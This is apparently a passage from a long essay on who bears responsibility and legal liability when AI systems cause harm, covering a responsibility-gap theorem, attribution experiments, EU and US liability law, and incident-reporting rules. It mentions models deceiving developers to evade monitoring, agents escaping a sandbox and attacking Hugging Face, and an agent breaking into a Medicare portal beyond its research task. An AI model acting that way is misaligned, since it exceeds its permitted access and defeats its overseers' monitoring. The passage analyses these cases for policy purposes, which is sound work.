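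The safety driver in the Uber crash is a harder case. She could have watched the road instead of her phone, so she had enough control and knowledge to deserve some blame. Porter and colleagues agree that she was negligent, but object that she alone faced criminal punishment despite well-documented engineering failures at Uber. Her fault does not reduce the fault of the managers who decided that one driver was enough.

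### A theorem about shares of responsibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, offer a mathematical version of the responsibility gap. They consider groups of people and AI agents and give each member a share of the responsibility for an outcome. They hold that a legitimate division must satisfy four axioms:

1. **Attributability:** only members who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
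2. **Foreseeability:** no member's share is larger than the probability that the member could assign to the outcome, given what it did and knew at the time.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one member's share reaches a fixed minimum.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if the group contains a feedback loop with at least one person and one AI agent. The workshop would have such a loop if the agent adapted to the bookkeeper's approvals while the bookkeeper adapted to the agent's results. If the agent submitted payments for approval and never adjusted, there would be no loop. In a loop, some outcomes depend only on how its members respond to each other. Under attributability, the members must bear all the responsibility for those outcomes.

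Tibebu and Shemtaga measure each AI agent's autonomy by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability that it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the other is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest product among the AI agents in the loop. They argue that no member can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ, because each depends on agents it cannot fully predict. If |C_min| is the number of members in the smallest such loop, their shares can add up to at most |C_min| × (1 − Λ). This total is less than 1, which violates completeness, whenever

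Λ > 1 − 1/|C_min|.

For a loop with three members, such as a trader and two trading agents, the threshold is 1 − 1/3, or about 0.667. Tibebu and Shemtaga describe a hypothetical trading firm where Λ is 0.621. Each member can bear up to 0.379 of the responsibility, so the three together can bear up to 1.137, which is enough to cover all of it. If Λ rises to 0.70, each can bear at most 0.30 and the three together 0.90, so a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that better audits or more transparency cannot solve this unless they also reduce the agents' autonomy.

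The threshold rises from 0.5 for a loop of two members to 0.9 for a loop of ten, so a company could meet the requirement by routing decisions through more people. Nissenbaum's first barrier suggests that adding people would make it harder to find someone to answer for the result.

Software also receives a share of the responsibility. In a loop of one human trader and two trading agents, when Λ is 0.621, the trader can bear at most 0.379 and the agents must bear the rest. If only people could be responsible, the trader's share would have to be 1, which the foreseeability axiom rules out whenever Λ is above zero.

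The limit of 1 − Λ is also flawed because it does not account for how common the outcome is. If a group's payments go wrong nine days out of ten, everyone in it can expect an error tomorrow, however independent its agents are.

Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold. This claim requires the members' foresight to add up to at least 1, a condition they derive from the NESS test. But that test only identifies causes and does not divide anything into shares. Their 3,000 simulated groups matched their predictions, but they acknowledge that this checks only the model's internal consistency.

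### Does responsibility have to add up to 1?

The proof fails without the completeness axiom, which Tibebu and Shemtaga defend with the Roman law principle that every actionable harm has a defendant. But a harm is actionable only if there is someone to sue, so the principle does not show that every harm has a responsible party. They also cite Bovens, but none of the seven elements in his definition of accountability requires anyone to divide responsibility into shares.

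Ethicists do not generally accept the axiom either. Responsibility can add up to less than 1, as when an earthquake breaks a vase or Matthias's technician loses the Mars vehicle. It can also add up to more than 1. Baum and colleagues write that "Responsibility is not a pie". Two people who together push a car off a cliff, for example, are not each half to blame. Similarly, if the researcher's agent leaks a draft partly because its safeguards failed, she and the company that built it can each be fully answerable.

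The law sometimes divides a loss into percentages, but it can also make each of several wrongdoers liable for all of it. Tibebu and Shemtaga mention this rule in support of completeness, though the shares of two fully liable people add up to 2. They also consider a weaker axiom, under which the shares need only add up to at least some fraction γ. The threshold then becomes 1 − γ/|C_min|, or about 0.833 for three members if at least half the responsibility must be assigned. This version still assumes that unassigned responsibility is a failure of the system, when part of what happened may have been bad luck.

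Part of the worry remains even if we reject completeness. If Λ were 0.95, the foreseeability axiom would limit every member's share to 0.05, so no member would bear much responsibility, whatever the total had to be. This is a numerical version of Matthias's argument. But because the axiom depends only on what a member actually knew, a developer that skipped its safety tests would bear less responsibility than one that ran them. Most people would hold the developer that skipped them more responsible, or at least would not hold it less responsible because of its ignorance.

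### Whom people blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online studies of how ordinary people assign responsibility when an AI system does harm. Across the studies, 689 people in the UK and the US read a short story in which someone's bank account is hacked. They rated each party from 0 to 100 on how far it caused the loss, how much blame it deserved and how well it could have foreseen the result. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

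The table gives the average ratings for causing the loss. Study 1 had 50 participants, study 2 recruited 159, and studies 3 and 5 recruited 160 each.

| Study | Story | Person | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person asks for money, and the AI decides to hack accounts | 42 | 80 |
| 2 | The person tells the AI to hack accounts | 82 | 62 |
| 2 | The person asks for money, and the AI decides to hack accounts | 51 | 80 |
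| 2 | The AI decides to seek power and to hack accounts for it | 48 | 78 |
| 3 | The AI tells the person to hack accounts | about 84 | about 56 |
| 3 | The AI asks for money, and the person decides to hack accounts | about 92 | about 26 |
| 5 | As in study 1, but the AI consists of a language model and a tool that acts | 25 | 69 for the model, 78 for the tool |

Participants usually rated whoever chose the harmful means as more responsible. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, they held the person more responsible than the AI system, whichever role the person had. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI system as less free to refuse an order. Once the AI had chosen to hack, whether it had also chosen the goal made no significant difference to the ratings.

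Participants were willing to blame software. In the first study, they gave the AI an average blame rating of 78 and the user 45, although most philosophers would say that an AI system cannot deserve blame. This result is an example of Nissenbaum's scapegoat barrier, at least for stories with no other target for blame.

Study 4, with another 160 participants, added the developer to the scenario. In one version the developer had discovered the danger in testing and released the system anyway, and in the other it had never run the tests. Participants gave the developer high causal ratings that did not differ significantly between versions. Adding the developer lowered the ratings for the user, especially when the user had only asked for money, but hardly affected those for the AI. People who know about the developer's decisions may therefore be less inclined to treat the user as a crumple zone.

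Describing the software in more detail had a similar effect. When the story divided the AI into a language model and a tool, the causal rating of the user who had asked for money fell from 51 to 25 and the blame rating fell from 50 to 28, although the user had done the same thing in both stories. Participants seem to have divided a fixed amount of responsibility among the parties, even though they rated each party on its own scale and didn't have to lower one rating to raise another.

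The participants rated one fictional crime and knew all the facts, so their ratings may not predict what a jury would do after weeks of disputed evidence. The comparisons with study 2 also involve different groups of participants. Still, the results give a forum a reason to check who drew the diagram of the system, because a lawyer defending a careless user could help the client just by describing the software as several separate components.

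## Deciding who is legally liable

A court can decide who must bear the furniture workshop's €4,800 loss without settling whether the bookkeeper deserves blame. It needs some explanation of the loss, but how much depends on the kind of claim. If nobody knows why a model failed, a claimant may lose one kind of claim but still win another.

### One injury, three kinds of claim

In a **negligence** claim, the claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care, breached it by acting carelessly, and so caused harm of a kind the law compensates. In a **product liability** claim, the claimant has to show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. **Vicarious liability** makes one person pay for another's wrong, even if the person paying did nothing wrong. It usually applies to an employer whose employee wrongfully injures someone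 in the course of their work.

Suppose a cleaning firm runs a heavy AI-controlled floor scrubber in an office building. One afternoon the robot hits a visitor standing in a corridor and breaks her ankle, costing her €60,000 in treatment and lost earnings. The employee who started the robot had left it in night mode, in which it moves at full speed because the building should be empty. The manufacturer had bought the robot's vision software from a smaller company. Engineers who examine the robot cannot say why the software failed to recognise her.

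The visitor would struggle to win a negligence claim against the manufacturer. She has to name something it should have done differently, such as testing the robot in dim corridors, and show that this would have prevented her ankle injury. She can't link any gap in the testing to her injury if nobody knows why the software failed. Common law courts sometimes infer carelessness from an accident that rarely happens without it, but machine learning systems make errors even when everyone has been careful. German courts make such claims easier. Since a 1968 case about contaminated poultry vaccine, they have required a manufacturer whose defective product caused harm to prove that it was not at fault.

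The claim against the cleaning firm doesn't depend on the software. The visitor needs to show that the robot was in night mode during office hours, that this was careless, and that in day mode it would have moved too slowly to break her ankle. A record of settings and speeds would be enough. In English and American law, the firm must then pay for its employee's mistake. Section 831 of the German Civil Code lets the firm avoid liability by proving that it chose and supervised the employee carefully.

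If the employee had chosen the right mode and the robot had still hit her, the firm could not be vicariously liable, because no human would have committed a wrong. The robot's error wouldn't count, because a robot has no legal duty to anyone. In 2019, an expert group advising the European Commission proposed closing this gap by making operators liable for autonomous machines as they would be for human helpers doing the same job. The EU has not adopted that rule.

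Product liability requires only that the robot was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that this caused the injury. The table shows what happens to each claim when a particular fact is missing.

| What nobody can establish | Negligence, against the manufacturer | Product liability, against the manufacturer | Vicarious liability, against the cleaning firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why the software failed to recognise her | Probably fails | Can succeed | Can succeed |
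| Whether the camera or the software failed | Probably fails | Can succeed, since the manufacturer answers for both | Can succeed |
| Which employee chose night mode | No effect | No effect | Can usually succeed |
| Whether day mode would have spared her | No effect | No effect | Fails |
| Whether the robot hit her or she tripped | Fails | Fails | Fails |

All three claims need an account of what physically happened. Only the negligence claim against the manufacturer is likely to need an account of the model's behaviour as well.

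Even a negligence claim can succeed without an explanation of why the AI system produced its output, if the defendant's mistake is simple enough. In November 2022, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying a ticket. The airline's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

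Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. The tribunal could still decide the case, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its website accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The case was a small claim and the decision does not bind other courts, but many disputes between companies and their customers will be similar.

### What the EU's new product liability rules cover

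The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 directive on product liability. The new directive originally applied to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and the old one still applied to those placed on it before that date, so neither covered products released on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the start to "after 8 December".

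The new rules cover all software except free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. Besides the manufacturer, several others may have to pay:

- the maker of a defective component, including software, if the manufacturer integrated it or agreed to its integration
- the importer or authorised representative, if the manufacturer is outside the EU, or failing both, the company that handles warehousing and dispatch
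- anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it
- a distributor that cannot name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person asking

A company that sells another firm's robot under its own brand counts as the manufacturer. None of these companies can use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person. This rule removes one of the barriers to accountability that Nissenbaum described, at least for the harms the directive covers.

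Only natural persons can claim for those harms, which are limited to death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used purely for professional purposes, and loss of data not used professionally. The visitor can claim her lost earnings because they result from her injury. The workshop cannot claim its €4,800, because a misdirected payment is a purely financial loss. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) likewise states that companies selling AI agents under their own brand are liable without fault for harm to people, but not for lost money.

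Liability without fault also requires the claimant to show a defect, so the parties can still dispute how good a system ought to be. An error is not always a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The scrubber is probably defective by this test. But if Cooper and colleagues' imagined skin cancer model misses a tumour, that may be one of the errors that its makers disclosed and doctors accepted. To show a defect, the patient might have to argue that the model performs worse than it should for people like her, which requires data about many patients.

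Courts must consider, among other things, the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after its release. The manufacturer of Matthias's lift could not escape liability merely by pointing out that the lift had changed its own settings. A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably arose after release, but not if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update under the manufacturer's control.

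### How the directive deals with missing explanations

The burden of proof remains with the injured person, but two provisions make it lighter.

Under Article 9, once the visitor has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the court must order the manufacturer to disclose the relevant evidence it has, limited to what is necessary and proportionate. The manufacturer cannot refuse outright because the evidence contains trade secrets, though the court can keep them confidential. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, so ten thousand pages of raw sensor data may not satisfy the order.

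Article 10 tells courts when to presume what the claimant cannot prove:

| What the court presumes | When |
|---|---|
| A defect | The defendant fails to disclose evidence it has to disclose |
| A defect | The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage |
| A defect | An obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use |
| The causal link | The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect |
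| A defect, the causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the claimant shows that what she cannot prove is likely |

The defendant can rebut every presumption. The obvious malfunction may be enough to raise a presumption in the visitor's favor. The manufacturer would then need to rebut it with its own explanation, for example that someone had covered the camera with tape.

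The final row addresses opaque models directly. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) gives machine learning as an example of technical complexity. It adds that a court can accept that a case is excessively difficult to prove without the claimant having to explain the AI system's characteristics or how they add to the difficulty.

How much the presumption helps depends on what "likely" means. German courts normally require the judge to be convinced of a fact, so having to show only that it is likely is a real help to claimants there. In Ireland, civil claimants already need to show only that something is more likely than not, so they gain little if "likely" means the same thing.

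A company can still benefit from keeping poor records. It has to disclose only evidence at its disposal, so it doesn't breach Article 9 by failing to produce a log it never made. The preamble partly closes this gap, because a product without legally required logging counts as breaking a safety rule and is therefore presumed defective. However, few products have to keep logs, and the AI Act's minimum retention period is only six months, whereas an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product's release, or 25 years for injuries that emerge slowly. A company that wants to rebut a presumption years later would do well to keep its logs longer than the minimum.

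A manufacturer is not liable if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, a defence that may matter a lot for AI. A developer might argue that nobody could have predicted a particular output. But researchers have known for years that vision systems miss people in unusual conditions, and a court could treat that as knowledge of the defect even if nobody had foreseen this corridor. Until courts decide such cases, it is hard to predict whether the defence would succeed.

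### Which countries are ready

Claimants can rely on an EU directive against a company only once it has become national law. Countries have until 9 December 2026 to do this for the Product Liability Directive, but in August 2026 many looked set to miss the deadline, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

| Progress in August 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
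| Law adopted | Croatia, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since joined the first group. According to *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October. Austria has published a draft, but no government bill had reached parliament by 4 December. If a country is late, its courts must read existing law in line with the directive as far as they can, and an injured person may be able to claim compensation from the state.

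The directive aims for uniform rules, but the national laws differ in ways that could decide a case. Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, report that Finland's draft excludes the defence of undiscoverable defects, while Germany, Denmark and the Netherlands keep it. Denmark's draft lets courts order a company to compile new documents from existing information, whereas Finland's covers only how a company presents the evidence it already has. Finland and Sweden also word the "excessive difficulties" threshold less strictly. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive allows this wording, so courts may have to decide.

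### The directive that the Commission withdrew

In 2022, the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company breached a duty of care and that an AI system's output caused the damage, courts could also have presumed that the breach led to the output. The visitor could not prove this link in her negligence claim against the manufacturer.

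The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the withdrawal as part of the Commission's wider drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

The withdrawal matters most for harms outside product liability, such as the workshop's lost money or a job candidate's unfair rejection by rating software. Both claimants have to rely on contracts or on national law, including any rules that help them get evidence.

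Members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive the proposal in October 2026. Alex Agius Saliba of the Socialists called its withdrawal a big mistake, and Kim van Sparrentak of the Greens wanted AI companies to answer for harm as the maker of an exploding phone charger would. Arba Kokalari of the centre-right replied that the AI Act already provides a full rulebook. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, another Socialist, discussed the gaps the withdrawal left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the AI supply chain.

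Kokalari's reply doesn't address the victims' complaint, because the AI Act sets rules for companies and lets authorities fine them, but a fine does not compensate anyone. The phone charger comparison is also weak, because the new Product Liability Directive already treats software like a charger if it injures someone. The dispute is about financial losses, discrimination and other harms that a charger doesn't cause.

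### How an American jury divided a Tesla crash

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran through a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV, and the crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo. McGee's foot had been on the accelerator, and Tesla argued that he alone was to blame.

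In *Benavides v. Tesla* (2025), a federal jury in Miami found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to warn of the danger. The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and assigned 33% of the responsibility to Tesla and 67% to McGee, who had settled with the victims separately. It also awarded punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate for a loss.

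| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's share of the losses | 33% of $129 million | $42.57 million |
| McGee's share of the losses | 67% of $129 million | $86.43 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | Set by the jury | $200 million |
| Total against Tesla | $42.57 million + $200 million | $242.57 million |

The two sides had agreed before the trial to cap punitive damages at three times the compensation, but they disagreed about whether that meant Tesla's share or the full $129 million. Using Tesla's share would reduce punitive damages to $127.71 million and the total to about $170 million, while using the full amount would set the cap at $387 million, too high to reduce the damages. Tesla said it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

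The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that Tesla had said it could not find key data from the crash, and that an expert working for the victims later recovered the data from the car's computer. Tesla denied deliberately hiding it. A claimant with less money for experts might have had to argue about Autopilot's behaviour without that data.

By the but-for test, McGee's inattention and a flaw in Autopilot could each have been decisive, in which case the Halpern-Pearl degree of responsibility would be 1 for both. Florida law required the jury to divide the loss, but the causal evidence gave it no reason to choose 33% over 40%, so the percentages are a judgment.

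### Is a chatbot a product?

American product liability law mostly comes from state courts, which developed it for physical goods. It is less settled than EU law on whether apps are covered. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind the chatbot app Character.AI after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used it heavily. The company argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech.

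In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. She held that the app was a product for claims about defects in its design, such as the failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions in it. She also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective or had caused the death.

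Conway's distinction between a chatbot's design and its words is clear for an age check, which engineers can add without changing the chatbot's text. It is much less clear for a model trained to be affectionate, because the design produces the words. European courts may face the same problem, because the EU directive's preamble excludes information from the definition of a product.

### "The AI did it"

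A defendant might argue that an AI system acted autonomously and so broke the link between the defendant's conduct and the harm. Air Canada came close to arguing this. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from using the defense that it caused the harm autonomously.

The law does not by itself make anyone liable. Defendants can still argue that their conduct did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was partly at fault. In California, the visitor with the broken ankle would still have to prove every element of her claim. The law only rules out the argument that the robot alone is to blame. A developer could still make a version of Matthias's argument in court by saying that it could not foresee what its model would do.

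Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators of both parties have called for civil and criminal liability for makers and users of advanced models, to give them more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. The word "unintended" matters because negligence claims are hardest to prove when nobody chose the harmful action. The draft is not law, and California relied on existing law when it sued OpenAI in November 2026.

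### Should liability depend on fault?

Strict liability means liability without fault. The main argument for it is that developers can explain their systems better than victims can, so a rule that requires victims to prove carelessness fails to deter carelessness.

Suppose the scrubber's manufacturer expects its robots to cause ten injuries a year, each costing €60,000. A €200,000 testing programme would prevent six of them and save €360,000, so it is worth running, and a manufacturer that skips it is negligent. But suppose only two of those six victims could ever prove that the missing tests caused their injuries.

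| Rule | Yearly cost to the manufacturer with testing | Yearly cost without testing |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if every victim could prove a valid claim | €200,000 | €360,000 |
| Negligence, if two of the six can prove it | €200,000 | €120,000 |
| Strict liability | €440,000 | €600,000 |

Negligence gives the manufacturer enough reason to test if explanations are easy to get, but without explanations the manufacturer saves €80,000 by not testing. Strict liability restores the incentive to test without requiring proof of what the tests would have found. It also gives the manufacturer a reason to look for ways to prevent the remaining four injuries, for which it would pay nothing under negligence.

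Strict liability may also lead companies to keep better records, because an engineer's incriminating note matters less if the company has to pay whether or not it was at fault. The note could still help prove a defect or, in the United States, justify punitive damages.

The same table also gives a reason to prefer fault-based liability. A manufacturer that tests properly pays €240,000 more under strict liability, and has to raise its prices or sell fewer robots. That may be a mistake if the robots replace something more dangerous. Under strict liability, the maker of an automated car that halved the number of crashes could pay more compensation than human drivers do now, because drivers usually pay only when they are at fault. One large claim may also ruin a small software company, or the company may be unable to buy insurance for a risk that nobody can estimate.

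Insurance and higher prices can spread the €240,000 over everyone who benefits from the robots, whereas under negligence the four people with broken ankles pay it. Making injured people pay seems a poor way to support innovation, but that leaves open what to do when a safer technology has to compete with one that is charged less for the harm it causes.

Misuse is a better argument for fault-based liability. If a criminal disguises a request so that a general-purpose model writes a convincing threat, the developer may have been unable to tell the request from a harmless one. Making the developer pay for every resulting loss would turn it into an insurer against crime. Under a fault-based rule, it would be liable only if its safeguards were not reasonable. The EU directive takes a middle course. The product must be defective, but if it is, an outsider's contribution to the harm does not reduce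 the manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer that left a known security hole open would have to pay for injuries an attacker caused through it.

Burgess would place responsibility further from the developer. In his account, whoever receives a service can refuse it, so the owner of an AI agent is ultimately responsible for what it does, and the end user is responsible for choosing to use the service. This argument is partly persuasive for the workshop, which could have demanded better terms or checked its payments by hand, but it fails for the visitor, who neither chose the robot nor had a chance to refuse it.

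The case for strict liability is stronger when AI systems physically injure bystanders, who have the least access to an explanation and no contract under which to demand one. The case is weaker for losses between businesses, which can agree in advance on what records to keep and who bears which risk. It is also weaker for crimes that a careful developer could not have prevented.

### When several companies are liable

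The visitor may have good claims against the robot's manufacturer, the vision software company and the cleaning firm. Under joint and several liability, she can collect the whole €60,000 from any one of them that is liable for her injury, but no more than that in total. Whoever pays can then try to recover part of it from the others.

This separates two explanations that a court would otherwise need at once. The visitor has to show that each company she sues is liable, but not how much each contributed. The companies can argue about that later, using their own logs and engineers, after she has been paid. If the software company has gone bankrupt, the other companies bear the loss instead of her.

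Article 12 of the European Union's directive applies joint and several liability to companies liable under the directive for the same damage. Article 13 adds that a third party's contribution does not reduce a company's liability, although the injured person's own fault can. Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability in negligence and product cases, so Tesla owed only 33% of the victims' losses. Under the EU directive, the same findings would let the victims claim full compensation from the manufacturer, which would have to pursue the driver for his share. But they would not get the $200 million in punitive damages, because the directive covers only their losses.

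One objection to the rule is that a company with a small part in the harm may have to pay for all of it. Claimants have a reason to look for the richest liable company, which will often be a large model developer. The rule can also ruin a small supplier. The directive lets a manufacturer agree by contract not to recover its payments from a small software company whose component was defective, but the injured person can still sue that company directly.

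California uses a compromise in most injury cases with several wrongdoers. Each can owe all of the economic losses, such as medical bills, but only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. If the visitor's €60,000 in expenses came with another €40,000 for pain, a company 10% at fault could have to pay up to €64,000. To divide the €40,000, a court would still have to decide the company's share of the fault, so it would need the explanation that joint and several liability otherwise lets it postpone.

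## Giving the account to regulators, affected people and investigators

A court can order a company to explain what its AI system did only after somebody has sued, but other forums can demand an account without a lawsuit. Regulators can require a report within days of an accident, and a person refused a loan or a job can ask for the reasons. Outside investigators may get access to the system itself, usually with the company's agreement.

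### Which incidents companies have to report

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

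California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover only frontier models, meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ calculations. Developers of these models have to report "critical safety incidents". New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's definition, which includes four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
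- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, which causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it does not count.

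| | AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Provider of the high-risk system | Developer of the frontier model | Developer of the frontier model |
| To whom | National market surveillance authority | California's Office of Emergency Services | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Shorter deadline | 10 days for a death, 2 days for critical infrastructure | 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury, to the police or another suitable authority | The same as in California |
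| When the clock starts | When the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident | When the developer discovers it | When the developer determines that it happened, or has enough facts to reasonably believe so |

Only California's law is fully in effect. It has applied since 1 January 2026, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. The RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Article 73's start date, 2 August 2026, has passed, but the article covers only high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for those systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so it is doubtful that any provider has to report under Article 73 yet.

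Providers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for these models sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days.

### Testing a near miss

Suppose a water utility uses a high-risk AI system, built on a frontier model, to keep the pressure in its pipes within safe limits. The system starts to raise the pressure far above the limit, and an operator switches it off before anything breaks. The table applies each law to this near miss and to three variations, assuming all three laws are in force.

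| What happened | AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator stops the system in time | No report | No report | No report |
| The model had also hidden its commands from the utility | No report | No report | No report |
| The model had hidden them from its developer's monitors, which shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | No report | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Nobody stops the system, and it wrecks the pumping station beyond repair without hurting anyone | 2 days | Probably no report, unless the damage is catastrophic | Probably no report, unless the damage is catastrophic |

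The first and last rows have the same technical cause, and an investigator could learn much the same from either. But no regulator has a record of the near miss, because an alert operator at the utility caught the problem. The second row is also odd, because the American laws count deception only if the model deceives its developer, even though the utility's staff are best placed to stop the system.

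A California official said the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI later asked California to strengthen the law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, July 2026), a survey of incident rules, points out that mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss, which would help authorities notice harms that look trivial one at a time. The furniture workshop's €4,800 loss is hardly serious harm to property, but an agent that misdirects one invoice in 10,000 could cause the same loss at thousands of businesses. The objection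 is that somebody has to read all these reports. The survey leaves open whether a recurring failure counts as one incident or many, which would greatly affect the number of reports about the invoice agent.

### What a first report leaves out

According to the text on Counsel Stack, a report under SB 53 must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The RAISE Act lists the same four items, and neither list includes the cause.

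The European Commission's template covers causes, but only through open questions such as "What is the likely cause?", and leaves the root cause for a final report. Sidhu and colleagues warn that such questions may produce uninformative answers if they come without guidance and no formal investigation follows. A framework from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, is more specific from the start. It distinguishes direct causes from contributing factors, and has categories for human error, deliberate misuse and relying too much on the system.

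A short first report has advantages, because two days after a pumping station fails, nobody is likely to know why, and a company that has to name a cause will guess. The bigger problem is that California and New York allow but do not require an amended report, so a developer could comply fully without ever telling the state what went wrong. Article 73 is better in this respect because it requires the provider to investigate and forbids it, before informing the authorities, to alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

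A company can report only the incidents it notices. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people reported 38.3% of incidents and automated monitors detected the rest. The figure comes from one kind of service, and monitors may do worse where the harm happens outside the provider's computers, as it did at the workshop. Because the deadlines run from discovery, a company with poor monitoring also has longer after an incident to report it. New York's "reasonable belief" rule stops a developer from delaying a report by refusing to conclude that an incident occurred, but it doesn't stop a developer from delaying by never looking for incidents.

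Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where both developers and members of the public can submit reports. The office must review developers' reports but is not required to review those from the public.

The public will learn little from the incident reports sent to California and New York. Both states exempt them from public records laws and will publish only anonymised yearly summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* says the consequences of a report are also unclear. New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first failure to report and up to $3 million for later ones. These penalties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, though smaller frontier developers must also report.

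*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends California's law as a way to gather evidence for later policy while the technology is changing quickly, but also says the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The current report seems unlikely to provide enough, since it has four fields and none of them covers the cause.

### How Australia learned about a breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent asked to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It retrieved public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information.

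Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to trace what happened next. The last two rows of the table come from ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). That early report dates the breach to 18 July, a month later than the tabled documents do.

| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
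|---|---|---|
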